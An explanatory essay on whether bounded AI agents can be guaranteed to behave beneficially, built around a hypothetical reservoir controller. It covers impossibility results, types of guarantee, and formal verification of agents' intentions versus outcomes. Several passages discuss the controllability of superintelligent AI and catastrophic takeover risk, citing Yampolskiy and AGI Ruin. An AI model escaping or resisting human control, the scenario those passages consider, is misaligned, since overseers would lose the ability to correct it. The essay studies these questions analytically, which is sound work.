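# Can a resource-bounded agent be guaranteed to behave beneficially in a complex world?

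## The question and the terms it needs

Machine ethics is research on building machines that behave ethically. Brundage (2014) argued in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* that this work may make good behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limited computation available to any agent, and the complexity of the world. Brundage added that even a complete technical solution to machine ethics would not be enough to ensure good outcomes for society.

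*Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2016) later reprinted the paper alongside one by Steve Omohundro with the opposite aim. Omohundro called for formal methods to prove that a system is safe, while Brundage found limits that Müller, introducing both papers, describes as serious and "deeply rooted in the nature of ethics itself". Researchers are still divided on this. Some want AI systems that are guaranteed to behave beneficially. Others hold that an agent with finite computation and knowledge can never have such a guarantee, because nobody can work out everything its actions will cause. To some extent the two sides mean different things by "guarantee", so both could be right.

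### Brundage's three grounds

The nature of ethics causes trouble in two ways. First, developers have to give a machine its principles, or examples from which to infer them. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, a survey that draws on Brundage, point out that flaws in either can lead the machine to principles nobody would accept. Second, some dilemmas may have no answer. Value pluralists, philosophers who believe in several basic values with no common measure, think that for some pairs of actions, neither is better and the two aren't equally good. In such a case there is no right choice to find, which rules out a guarantee that the machine will always do the single best thing. A designer could still promise that the machine will pick an option that no other option beats, because any finite number of options includes at least one.

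The computational ground is that predicting the effects of an action in a complicated social situation may take more computation than any machine has. As Cave and colleagues report the argument, even a flawless moral reasoner with perfect information could then make an unacceptable decision.

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) discusses the complexity of the world by quoting Brundage on robots in combat. Under the laws of war, whether a robot may fire can depend on whether a building is a church or a hospital, or whether a woman is pregnant. Brundage doubts that humans or machines can always settle such questions by algorithm, and compares the difficulty to the "frame problem" of how a machine can tell which of countless facts are relevant to its next action. Human soldiers get these things wrong too, and Brundage suggests that their mistakes may come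 from the limits of finite agents rather than from a problem that engineers will one day solve. The mistakes are weak evidence of such limits, because soldiers also make mistakes out of tiredness and fear, which don't affect machines.

Few people in the field would dispute that such an agent cannot be guaranteed to behave beneficially. Cave and colleagues presume that most machine ethicists would agree that ethical reasoning does not guarantee good decisions; the case for building it into machines rests on the hope of partial, incremental improvement. But "cannot be guaranteed" includes no failure rate, so it applies equally to a machine that fails one time in ten and one that fails once in a billion years. The difference matters more for machines than for people, because a manufacturer may run one system all over the world, and a small error repeated everywhere adds up.

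Cave and colleagues also describe some ways Brundage's further claim, about society, could come true. Hackers or a malicious designer could corrupt a machine that reasons well. People who hand over their decisions to a machine may lose the skill to make them, and the machine is most likely to fail in unusual situations, when they need that skill.

### An agent at a reservoir

A hypothetical agent runs a reservoir above a town. It receives water levels and weather forecasts, and every hour it opens or closes each of 30 gates. Its owners want it to prevent both floods and drought. These aims conflict because the reservoir needs empty space to hold storm water and enough stored water to supply the town through a dry summer.

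Jilk takes a definition of an agent from the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, and it fits the reservoir well. The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle *k* the agent outputs an action *yₖ*, here one setting of the 30 gates, and the environment returns an observation *xₖ*, here the new water levels and forecast. The environment is everything outside the agent that its actions affect and that sends it observations, from the gate motors to the river and the people who live beside it. The history is the full record so far, *y₁x₁y₂x₂ … yₖ₋₁xₖ₋₁*. A policy *p* is the rule that gives the agent's next action for every history:

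*yₖ = p(y₁x₁y₂x₂ … yₖ₋₁xₖ₋₁)*

The words "every history" include histories that never happened. Suppose the agent has run the gates for ten years without a flood. Its hourly decisions, about 87,600 of them, all belong to one history. The policy also determines what the agent would have done in storms that never came, and a promise about next year has to cover those. Chatham House, the London policy institute, notes that the data such systems learn from capture only past patterns, so it is rarely possible to guarantee that a system in an open and complex environment will never meet inputs that it handles badly.

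### What "bounded" covers

A bounded agent chooses its actions with limited computation, memory, time and knowledge. At the reservoir, each limit constrains the agent at a different point.

Computation limits how far ahead the agent can plan. Each of the 30 gates is open or closed, so there are 2³⁰ settings, or about 1.07 billion. The agent cannot find the best setting by judging the gates one at a time, because two releases that are harmless apart may meet at a bend downstream and overflow the bank. If its computer can assess a billion plans a second, checking every setting for the next hour takes about one second. Checking every plan for the next two hours means 2⁶⁰ combinations and takes more than 36 years, and for three hours it takes about 39 billion years.

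Memory limits how the agent can store its policy. The simplest way would be a table with one row for each history, but even if the agent received only one of ten possible water levels each hour, the table for a single day would need at least 10²⁴ rows. The agent therefore has to use a program that throws away most of the past, including some information that may turn out to matter.

Time here means wall-clock time. If a flood will crest in forty minutes, the agent has forty minutes. A faster computer can run more steps before the deadline, but a given method still needs the same number of steps. For this reason, Stenseke (2023) measures computation in machine operations rather than seconds in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, a study of which ethical problems computers can solve.

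An agent may also be limited by what it knows. The gauges do not show a tree stuck in a culvert, or children camping on a gravel bank below the dam. Extra computing power will not reveal them if nothing in the agent's data depends on them. Brundage's computational ground describes the reverse situation, in which the agent knows everything but cannot work out what follows. Anyone who claims that a guarantee is impossible should say which limit the claim relies on, since a faster chip may ease a limit on computation and another gauge may ease a limit on knowledge.

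### What a guarantee can promise

A guarantee is a justified statement that an agent will meet a stated standard. An agent that set the gates by tossing coins might go a century without flooding the town, but only by luck, so nobody would have been justified in promising it.

An absolute guarantee for the reservoir would be that the town will never flood, whatever the weather. If even one possible storm would flood the town despite the policy, the guarantee is false, however unlikely that storm is. Jilk means this kind of guarantee when objecting to words such as "guarantee" and "ensure" in writing on AI safety, but allows that some methods may still give people some confidence that one design is safer than another.

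A probabilistic guarantee would be "The chance that the town floods in the next hundred years is at most 1%." If the risk is independent and the same every year, the yearly chance can be at most about one in ten thousand. Many towns would accept that guarantee, although a flood could still happen tomorrow. If a thousand towns had the same guarantee, up to ten would be expected to flood within the century.

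A conditional guarantee holds if a stated world model and a stated specification are correct. A world model is a formal description of how the environment responds to actions, and a specification is a precise statement of which behaviour or outcomes count as acceptable. A conditional guarantee for the reservoir might be "If the hydrologists' model of the river is right, and if 'flood' means water over the embankment, the town will not flood." Even if the proof is perfect, the town can still end up under water because of a landslide that the model leaves out, or a burst drain behind the embankment, which the specification doesn't count as a flood. Probabilistic guarantees are usually conditional too, since the 1% has to come from some model of the weather.

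Finally, a guarantee may hold only in the long run: "As the years go by, the average number of floods per year will fall towards zero." In symbols, if *F(T)* is the number of floods in the first *T* years, then *F(T)/T* tends to 0 as *T* grows. An agent that floods the town once a year for fifty years while it learns, and then never again, satisfies this guarantee. After 5,000 years its average is 50/5,000, or one flood per century, and still falling. The guarantee sets no limit on floods in the first fifty years, which are the years the town's present inhabitants care about.

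Given this list, Brundage's claim makes most sense as a denial that beneficial behavior can be certain. The three grounds alone do not show that a small, stated probability of failure is unachievable, or that a guarantee tied to a model must fail.

### Words for hard problems

Arguments that a guarantee is impossible often use the theory of computation, which sorts problems by what it takes to solve them. In this theory, a "problem" is a family of questions, such as "does this program ever stop?" asked of every possible program.

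A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) uses this kind of result to construct a moral example. A guard must release a programmer who has written a fully working control device, and must hold one whose code is malicious. Although the guard has all the information, everything happens deterministically, and exactly one choice is right, no algorithm can always find that choice. The reservoir agent would face the same difficulty if contractors offered it new gate software and it had to be able to decide, for every possible program, whether it would ever leave the gates stuck open.

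Many decidable problems still cannot be solved in practice. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. A problem is intractable if algorithms can solve it but none does so in polynomial time.

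Judging each gate on its own takes 30 steps for 30 gates and 60 steps for 60, but each extra gate doubles the work of checking every combination. Stenseke gives the example of a salad bar, where someone who can imagine the taste of one combination per second needs about 34 years to be sure of the best salad from 30 ingredients. But to show that a problem is intractable, one has to rule out every faster method, and counting combinations does not do this.

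NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time check can confirm a "yes". For example, the question "Is there a setting of the gates that keeps every gauge below its red line?" is in NP if a fast simulator can test any proposed setting. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for each of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, is unproved. A proof that a problem is NP-hard is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that the problem is intractable.

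PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the work takes. It contains all of NP. One example is deciding whether an operator who resets the gates each hour, after seeing what the river has done, can keep the town dry for 24 hours whatever the river does. A computer can explore this tree of possibilities one branch at a time, using only enough memory for the current branch, but the search takes a long time because there are so many branches.

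These labels describe the worst case over a family of questions. One dam with one control program is a single case, and it may be an easy one. Jilk, who argues that no automated procedure can check every agent against a set of rules, gives a simple example of an easy case. A person can readily prove that an agent that never outputs any action is harmless by those rules. So anyone who argues from undecidability or NP-hardness that a particular system will fail also needs a reason to think that this system is one of the hard cases.

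## Telling a hard goal from an impossible one

Someone who calls a beneficial agent impossible may mean that no beneficial policy exists, that human designers could never find one, or that nobody could know if they had. Each claim needs its own evidence. Alignment is the usual word for making AI systems act in line with human intentions or values. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that people cannot reliably build or certify a system that meets its target in open-ended use. Even if that is right, well-behaved systems could exist that nobody could identify.

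### Existence, search and knowledge

It is fairly easy to argue that a beneficial policy exists. Suppose a team of wise, well-informed people could keep the town safe for the next century if they worked the gates themselves. Fill in the table, which has one row for each history, with the setting the team would choose in each case. The table is finite because the gauges can report only a finite number of levels and a century has a finite number of hours. A computer that looked up the right row every hour would make the same choices as the team, so it would keep the town just as safe. Mathematicians call a proof like this nonconstructive because it shows that something exists without producing it. For example, one can prove that there is a prime number with 10¹⁰⁰ digits, though nobody will ever write it down.

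The proof depends on the assumption that the wise team could protect the town in every possible storm. If some storm could bring more water than the dam can pass, the town will flood in that storm whichever table is used. Less obviously, there may be no successful policy even if each storm could be handled on its own. Suppose two storms give identical readings until noon, but by eleven the gates must be open for one and shut for the other. No policy, including the wise team's, can handle both correctly, because the readings up to eleven are the same.

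A critic can also fairly object that a table copying a team of people is not a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans. The table shows that some program would behave well, but not whether the programs companies want to build can.

The bigger objection is that nobody can build the table. To fill in a row, the designer must know what the wise team would do in that situation, and there are far too many rows. Trying out tables is hopeless too. With ten possible water levels, even a two-hour table has 110 rows, ten for the first reading and a hundred for the first two readings together. The number of ways to fill those rows with gate settings has 994 digits.

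But a designer doesn't need a table if a short program would choose the same settings. The difficulty is then to find the program. In *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky (2022) attributes nearly all of the danger to this kind of difficulty: "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle." Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Neural networks provide an example of a simple solution that took decades to find. Most networks used a fragile function called the sigmoid until researchers discovered that max(*x*, 0), which is much simpler, works far better. Yudkowsky fears that people will not find the equivalent for alignment before they need it.

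A contractor might deliver perfect gate software by luck, so finding a beneficial policy is different from knowing that it is beneficial. A proof that no beneficial policy exists would make both searching and checking pointless, whereas a proof that checking is hard would not rule out good policies or the chance of finding one by luck. Designers can also restrict their search to programs simple enough to check, but no program that simple may be good enough at the job.

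### Grades of impossibility

The strongest obstacle is a contradiction in the goal. Suppose the reservoir's owners require that it always be at least 60% full, in case of drought, and at least 50% empty, in case of flood. No engineer can meet both requirements, because they add up to 110% of its capacity.

A goal can make logical sense and still be physically impossible. An agent that used electricity from the dam's turbines to pump all the water back up, and had power left over to sell, would violate the conservation of energy.

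The lookup table for a single day is possible in principle but would need more resources than anyone could feasibly supply. Each row has to store 30 open-or-closed choices, so the table's 10²⁴ rows would fill about 190 billion hard drives of 20 terabytes each. A table for a week would need at least 10¹⁶⁸ rows, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so in practice it is physically impossible. A second spillway is feasible, though expensive.

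Resource limits usually apply to a particular method, and a better method may avoid them. For example, a short program would make the hard drives unnecessary. A contradiction goes away only if someone changes the goal. The reservoir's owners could instead ask for it to be 60% full in spring and 50% empty in autumn.

People also say "impossible" when they have no particular obstacle in mind. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between a mathematical proof from stated axioms and "I can't see any way to do that". The second is useful information about how hard a problem looks, but it belongs to none of these grades.

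### Writing out the quantifiers

The words "every", "some" and "no" do much of the work in an impossibility argument, and their order matters. Let *S(M, a)* mean that method *M* settles, with a valid proof, whether agent *a* is safe. Then compare:

*No method works for every agent: ¬∃M ∀a S(M, a)*

*No method works for any agent: ∀a ¬∃M S(M, a)*

Only the second claim implies that no agent can ever be shown safe. Suppose one inspector can determine whether gate program A is safe but not B, and another can determine whether B is safe but not A. Neither inspector can check every program, but the owners can still get an answer about both.

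Rice's theorem, which describes properties of programs that no algorithm can decide, supports a claim of the first form. The second form is false. Yampolskiy, who believes advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, gives the counterexample of a fixed tic-tac-toe program, which anyone can verify from its source code.

*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) concludes that safety research faces an impossibility with "no computational escape routes". It claims to rule out Constitutional AI, a method of training models on written principles, arguing that following a complex constitution requires universal approximation. But universal approximation is a property of a family of networks, meaning that for almost any function, some network in the family comes close to it. A trained network computes only one function, and the family includes networks that always give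 the same harmless output. So what the family can represent does not by itself show that any particular network is unsafe.

### Four relaxations

An impossibility argument with its quantifiers in order may still rule out less than it seems to, because it sets a very high standard. To test for this, one can check whether the argument still holds for one chosen design, with some probability of failure allowed, under a stated world model, or for a narrower task. Lipton (2009), in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, likewise recommends responding to a proof that no tool of a certain kind can solve a problem by looking at tools of other kinds. For example, Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that nobody can trisect every angle with a compass and an unmarked straightedge, but two marks on the straightedge make it possible.

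Engineers can make the problem easier by choosing a design they can analyse, since they don't have to handle arbitrary programs. The halting problem is undecidable in general, but a program must stop if its only loops run a fixed number of times. Lipton adds that Microsoft's Terminator project had good success in determining whether real programs could hang the operating system. However, a mathematician who works on tilings replied to Lipton that people in that field regularly run into undecidability, and warned against assuming that it affects only impractical cases. AI systems that learn their behaviour from data may also be much harder to analyse than a program written to be easy to analyse.

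One problem in distributed computing is impossible for any deterministic procedure to solve but can be solved with randomness. Several computers must agree on one value by sending messages, which may take any length of time, so no computer can detect whether another has crashed or is only slow. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement if even one computer may fail. As *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* recounts, researchers spent the next two decades finding ways around this result, including coin flips. The theorem remains true, but computers that use coin flips can reach agreement with probability 1.

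*Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), concludes that the results based on limits of deduction, such as undecidability, rule out 100% guarantees of security. A guarantee of 99.99% is still compatible with those results.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that the difficulty remains even if a small error is tolerated. According to Großmann, its central result is that, in certain settings, checking whether a sufficiently expressive policy meets a stringent safety requirement is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that an unsafe case can be confirmed quickly once someone points to it, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm that there are none. The result concerns the worst case over a whole class of policies, so even if it holds when a small error is allowed, it may not apply to a particular policy designed to be easy to check.

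Yampolskiy objects to accepting any probability of human extinction, because "there is no such thing as partial safety" when extinction is at stake. Taken literally, this would treat a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction as no better than an even chance. Yudkowsky is also pessimistic about AI, but he would accept a powerful AI that did some crucial task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. An argument that perfect safety is impossible therefore supports only Yampolskiy's conclusion, even though the two writers can look like allies.

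A stated world model can also make an otherwise impossible guarantee possible. In the standard version of the agreement problem, an adversary chooses the order in which messages arrive. In *Byzantine Consensus in the Random Asynchronous Model*, Danezis, Komatovic and colleagues (2025) assumed a random order instead and obtained probabilistic guarantees that are impossible against the adversary. They also proved new impossibility results for their own model. Such an assumption may be false, however. Another reader of Lipton's post described aircraft designers who dismiss certain failures as too unlikely and so use less redundancy than the theory requires, though nobody can quantify the risk.

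The last relaxation is to narrow the task. Großmann concedes that the hardness results are worst-case and that narrow, well-specified objectives may be achievable under restricted conditions, such as limiting an agent to approved actions. At the reservoir, the owners might give up on "benefit the town" and ask only that the agent never open more than 20 gates at once, which a simple lock can enforce. But narrowing can go too far. *AGI Ruin* points out that a sponge is very safe but does nothing to stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI. Likewise, Jilk's provably harmless agent, which never acts, would let the town flood in the first big storm.

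### Who has to prove what

The control problem is how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. Yampolskiy complains that safety researchers assume this problem is solvable, although nobody has published a proof or even a rigorous argument that it is. He says computer scientists normally show that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it.

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, put the burden of proof on those who call friendly AI impossible. He argued that their claim covers every possible mind design, so a single counterexample would refute it, and that people should therefore study the challenge "in the best available technical detail" before they declare it impossible. Yampolskiy quotes this passage with approval, so the two disagree mostly about what to presume while the question is open.

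The lookup table meets part of Yampolskiy's demand. It shows that if a team of people could get good results, some machine could too, so the idea involves no contradiction. But it gives no method for controlling a superintelligence that keeps rewriting and improving itself, which is the case Yampolskiy cares about most. Yampolskiy chose to analyse this hardest variant because a solution to it would cover the easier ones. If the hardest variant is impossible, though, the easier ones may still be solvable, and Yampolskiy leaves them to future work. The proof of impossibility is also incomplete. In their table of known results, Brcic and Yampolskiy mark the result on the uncontrollability of AI as not rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions".

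So neither side has proved its case, and who should bear the burden of proof depends on what somebody proposes to do. Research on a problem that turns out to be unsolvable wastes money and effort. Running a dangerous system on the assumption that its problems are solvable could do far more harm, so the burden there should fall on whoever wants to run it. In support of this, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, with alignment research, which has to demonstrate what a system cannot be made to do. A safety claim should therefore count as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests, and a score of 99.9% matters less than the 0.1% of cases that failed. For an agent that sets the gates every hour, 0.1% is about nine bad decisions a year.

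A proof of impossibility would also matter for policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Großmann quotes it, wants AI development to stop until somebody solves the alignment problem, which would make the pause permanent if there is no solution.

### Perpetual motion and flight

Pessimists often compare safe superintelligence to perpetual motion, which inventors pursued for centuries in vain. Optimists compare it to heavier-than-air flight, which people dismissed as impossible before it was achieved. Lord Kelvin's famous dismissal of flight is a weak example, since Lipton notes some evidence that Kelvin never made it. Lipton's better example is an early twentieth-century paper that claimed to prove no chemical rocket could reach orbit. The physics was careful, but the author tacitly assumed that a rocket's mass stays constant, when it actually falls as the rocket burns fuel.

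Perpetual motion is impossible by all the tests above. Conservation of energy applies to every machine, so changing the design, allowing some failures, assuming a more realistic world or building a smaller machine doesn't help. Nobody has found a comparable law against beneficial AI. The nearest candidate is an argument that feedback between self-maintaining machines and their surroundings must outpace any attempt at correction, but its premises are much less secure than conservation of energy. A promise that an agent will never cause harm in any possible world is comparable to a promise of perpetual motion, because for any useful agent, one can describe a world in which its actions end badly.

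Birds proved that something heavier than air could fly long before anyone knew how to build a machine that did. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter offers humans as a similar example, since they are minds and some of them are nice and wish they were nicer. This is decent evidence that good minds can exist, but weaker evidence that minds far more powerful than ours can be good. It is no evidence that anyone can certify in advance that a mind will behave well, since people cannot do that for each other.

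The pioneers of flight could also study a crash and build another machine. According to *AGI Ruin*, the builders of a sufficiently dangerous AI would have to get it right on the first critical try.

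## Choosing what to guarantee: intentions, actions or outcomes

Builders who have only one try want to know beforehand that their AI will behave well, and some well-known writing on AI risk suggests they could. Jilk collects examples of this "language of certainty": "guarantee" and "ensure" in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, "ensure" and "prove" in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), and "exact application of an exact art" in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter.

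Some of these phrases are more cautious in context. Right after the words about an exact art, Yudkowsky adds, "And maybe then we can win." Russell and colleagues want AI whose benefits "are guaranteed", but they define verification as methods that give "high confidence" that a system will satisfy formal constraints. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes verification as a way to reach "justified confidence".

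Jilk's other, more important complaint is that writers on AI safety do not always distinguish between an agent's intentions, its actions and their outcomes. A proof about one may establish nothing about the others.

### Good and bad histories

To define good behaviour, Jilk starts from histories of actions and observations. *H* is the set of all possible histories that end with an observation, plus the empty history from before the agent has done anything. *G* is the set of good histories within *H*. An agent with policy *p* passes if, after any good history *h*, its next action keeps the history good whatever observation *x* follows:

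*for every h in G and every x: h p(h) x is in G*

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, which here is *G*. Validation means showing that the specification captures what people want. Russell and colleagues phrase these as the questions "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?"

In the reservoir example, where the agent may never open more than 20 gates at once, *G* contains every history that obeys this rule. Jilk requires *G* to be non-trivial, meaning that some histories are good and some are not. This excludes cases where every agent would behave well or none could.

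*G* must also be viable, so that an agent can always stay good. The empty history has to be good, and after every good history there has to be a good next action. As printed, the second condition has its quantifiers in an order that lets the right action depend on an observation that arrives only afterwards. Suppose a rule requires the gates to be open in exactly those hours that end with the water above a red line. For each possible reading, some setting would have been right, but the agent has to choose before it sees the reading. The proof in Jilk's paper relies on a stronger condition, in which a single action *y* suits every next observation:

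*for every h in G there is a y such that, for every x, h y x is in G*

For the 20-gate rule the order makes no difference, because the latest reading has no effect on whether the agent obeyed.

The town might try to put its real concern into *G* by calling a history good only if the flood gauge in the market square never reads "wet". That rule isn't viable, because *H* contains every sequence of readings, including a "wet" after any gate setting, so no action is certain to keep the history good. Excluding the wet readings requires a model of the river in which "wet" cannot follow certain actions. Without a model, *G* can only constrain the agent's own actions.

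### Where the agent ends

What counts as an agent's action depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. Suppose the reservoir's computer runs three programs. A perception program turns the gauge readings into statements such as "a flood is coming", a decision program chooses to release water, and a control program turns that choice into signals to the 30 gates. Motors then turn and water flows.

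The widest boundary Jilk considers runs along the computer's digital inputs and outputs. The agent's actions are then the signals to the gates, and proving anything about what happens beyond that boundary requires predicting electronics and physics. One can also draw the boundary around the decision program alone, so that the action is the choice to release water and even the signals to the gates are consequences.

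A guarantee about intentions covers only what the decision program chooses. A guarantee about actions covers the signals that leave the computer, whatever their effects. A guarantee about outcomes covers what happens in the world.

| Target | A possible promise to the town | What the promise leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions | The decision program never chooses a plan that it predicts will flood the town. | Its information may be wrong, and the control program may carry out the plan badly. |
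| Actions | The computer never signals for more than 20 gates to be open. | A gate may jam, and a big storm may call for 25 open gates. |
| Outcomes | The town will not flood in the next hundred years. | The model of the river behind the promise may be wrong, and the town may still run dry. |

Jilk uses an extreme example to show how little a proof about intentions can establish. Developers add a component that receives the agent's inputs. Each cycle, it outputs G if it chooses a good action and B if it chooses a bad one. Its specification requires it to always output G, and the developers write it to do so whatever it receives, which makes the proof easy. At the reservoir, the component would output G every hour. The control program could open all 30 gates on a dry afternoon and the proof would remain correct, because the gates are outside the component and their opening counts only as a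 consequence. Jilk stipulates that the component has some influence on the rest of the system, but this could be as slight as switching on a green lamp in the control room.

Nobody proposes to protect a town this way, but the example suggests a test for real proofs. If a proof would still hold after the system was rewired so that the gates did the opposite of what the verified component chooses, then the proof does not cover the gates.

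A subtler version of the problem occurs in software that checks the reasoning of language models. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a verifier called Safe that checks the proof of each step, but a language model writes the statements to be proved, and nothing checks whether they are the right ones. The system built for that paper had the same problem when the model under test also supplied the condition to check, because the checker then verified a condition that might have been wrong.

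### Verifying the layer that decides

Jilk argues mainly against a more serious proposal, the layered design that Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster put forward in 2013. Its top layer is a logical program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, where a belief is a stored statement such as "the river is high". Lower layers handle perception and movement. The method verifies only the top layer.

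In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) list every statement that the lower layers could send up. They then use a model checker, a tool that explores all possible runs of a program, to examine the agent's decisions for every combination, so they don't need a model of the outside world. They prove □**B**¬bad, that the agent will always believe that nothing bad is happening, instead of the usual □¬bad, that nothing bad will ever happen. Here □ means "at all future moments", **B** means "the agent believes" and ¬ means "not".

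They paraphrase the second formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which is weaker than the formula. If all its gauges failed, a reservoir agent might have no belief about flooding. It would then satisfy the paraphrase but not the formula, which requires it to believe that there is no flood. Researchers still use properties about what an agent believes. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example that a robot will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location", and suggests translating such properties into ordinary language so that people without formal training can check them against what they need. A translation would at least show these readers that the property is about the agent's beliefs.

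Jilk objects that layered designs make proofs manageable by leaving out the hard part, and compares this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are harder for computers than formal reasoning. To turn a logical decision into the right movement, an agent needs symbols that refer to the right things, a model of the world and a workable plan, and it may change its intentions partway through.

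The rule "never kill a human" shows the difficulty. Jilk grants that the system can recognise humans, so only "kill" needs defining. A list of methods, such as weapons and poisons, will never be complete, and an agent that gains from a death will find one that is not on it. At the reservoir, the list would probably not include opening a gate above a gravel bank where children are camping. The designers could instead write "do not be the cause of a human's death", but then they have to define "cause". That involves questions of responsibility and acceptable risk, since every release of water slightly raises somebody's risk of drowning.

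The argument about lists is strongest for a general agent that searches widely for ways to achieve its goals. A gate controller has far fewer options, and its designers might cover the dangerous ones. Jilk accepts that a limited, abstract method can be useful in a "narrow and regulated domain".

Dennis and colleagues, who designed the method, claim less than this criticism might suggest. They write that their guarantees are about "the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". They think a guarantee about the real world would rest on assumptions buried so deep in a model that users, and perhaps even the modellers, would not notice them. They want to state those assumptions openly and have the control system analysed separately. They mainly want to know whether the software ever deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe, because this helps them judge whether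 it would decide as a human operator would with the same information.

The two sides mostly agree about outcomes, and Jilk acknowledges that Fisher's group discusses at length how hard it is to predict consequences. They still disagree about the gap between intentions and actions. Part of that gap is ordinary software, such as the reservoir's control program, which engineers can also test or verify.

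A simulated rescue shows how far verified choices can fall short of good outcomes. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) studied a robot that should stop people from walking into a hole. Before each move, a component called a consequence engine predicts the result of every available action and keeps the ones that are best for the humans. The researchers tested the engine on four abstract actions with every combination of four possible bad results, and proved that it selects an action it predicts will put a human in the hole only if it predicts that every other action will too.

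Before testing the engine on its own, they had put the robot and two simulated humans on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The first human never fell in, but the second did with probability 0.71875. The robot's first move took it to a far corner, the closest safe square to its goal, which left the hole between it and the second human. This move was correct by the engine's own standard, but the engine evaluated only one action at a time, so it could not account for a harmless move making a later rescue impossible.

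The 72% figure is weak evidence about real robots. The grid was crude, and Dennis and colleagues note that the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares. In earlier experiments with small physical robots playing the humans, the rescuer always saved the "human" when only one was in danger. When two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

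Engineers can include the missing layers in the proof by stating their assumptions about them. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) splits a system into the controller and physical dynamics, which standard tools can analyse, and the sensors and the neural network that interprets their readings. The proof takes the form ⟨*A*, *M*, *P*⟩, meaning that if the rest of the system satisfies assumption *A*, then component *M* has property *P*. At the reservoir, *A* might be that the water level estimated from a camera is never off by more than 10 centimetres. This partly answers Jilk, since the accuracy of perception is now an explicit condition in the proof. But engineers still have to show that the camera is that accurate in fog, at night and when branches float past.

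The verified layer also has to stay small. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview with Muehlhauser, Fisher said that verifying very large agents is likely to be infeasible. In his group's approach at the time, even planning took place in the lower layers, and the top layer chose among the plans it received. A reservoir agent built this way could choose flawlessly and still flood the town if every plan from its lower layers would cause a flood.

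Even so, knowing an agent's intentions can help predict outcomes. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. Similarly, the town might learn more from knowing that a capable agent is trying to keep it dry than from a list of gate settings. But a proof about the agent's intentions doesn't establish that it is competent or that circumstances will allow it to succeed, and the prediction depends on both.

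### Harmless and beneficial

An agent that never opens a gate obeys the 20-gate rule, but it can still let the town flood. Suppose the reservoir has room for another 6 million cubic metres of water, and a storm brings in 200 cubic metres a second. The reservoir fills in 8 hours and 20 minutes, and water then pours over the dam and floods the town.

Computer scientists make a similar distinction between safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Safety properties are enough for a harmless agent, but a beneficial one must also satisfy a liveness property. Dennis and colleagues write this as ◇good, where ◇ means "at some future moment", and again check only that the agent comes to believe it. Without a deadline, this requirement is very weak. "The town will eventually be dry" is satisfied even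 if the flood just drains away on its own. Jilk's *G* cannot enforce such a requirement, because no finite history violates it.

A rule with a deadline works better, such as "If the water passes the amber mark, open at least ten gates at the next hourly setting." But a duty to act can clash with a prohibition. Suppose the owners also forbid opening any gate while a camera shows people on the gravel bank. If the water passes the amber mark while the camera shows people there, no setting obeys both rules, so *G* is no longer viable. Prohibitions on opening gates never clash with each other, because an agent can obey them all by keeping the gates shut. This makes it much easier to write viable rules for a harmless agent than for a beneficial one.

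One solution is to rank the harms. In the design behind the rescue robot, the suggested scores are 0 for a person who is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole, so the robot may bump into someone to stop them from falling. This guarantees only that the robot picks the option it predicts will be least bad. Jilk leaves such comparative standards aside because an agent that meets one may still do something bad.

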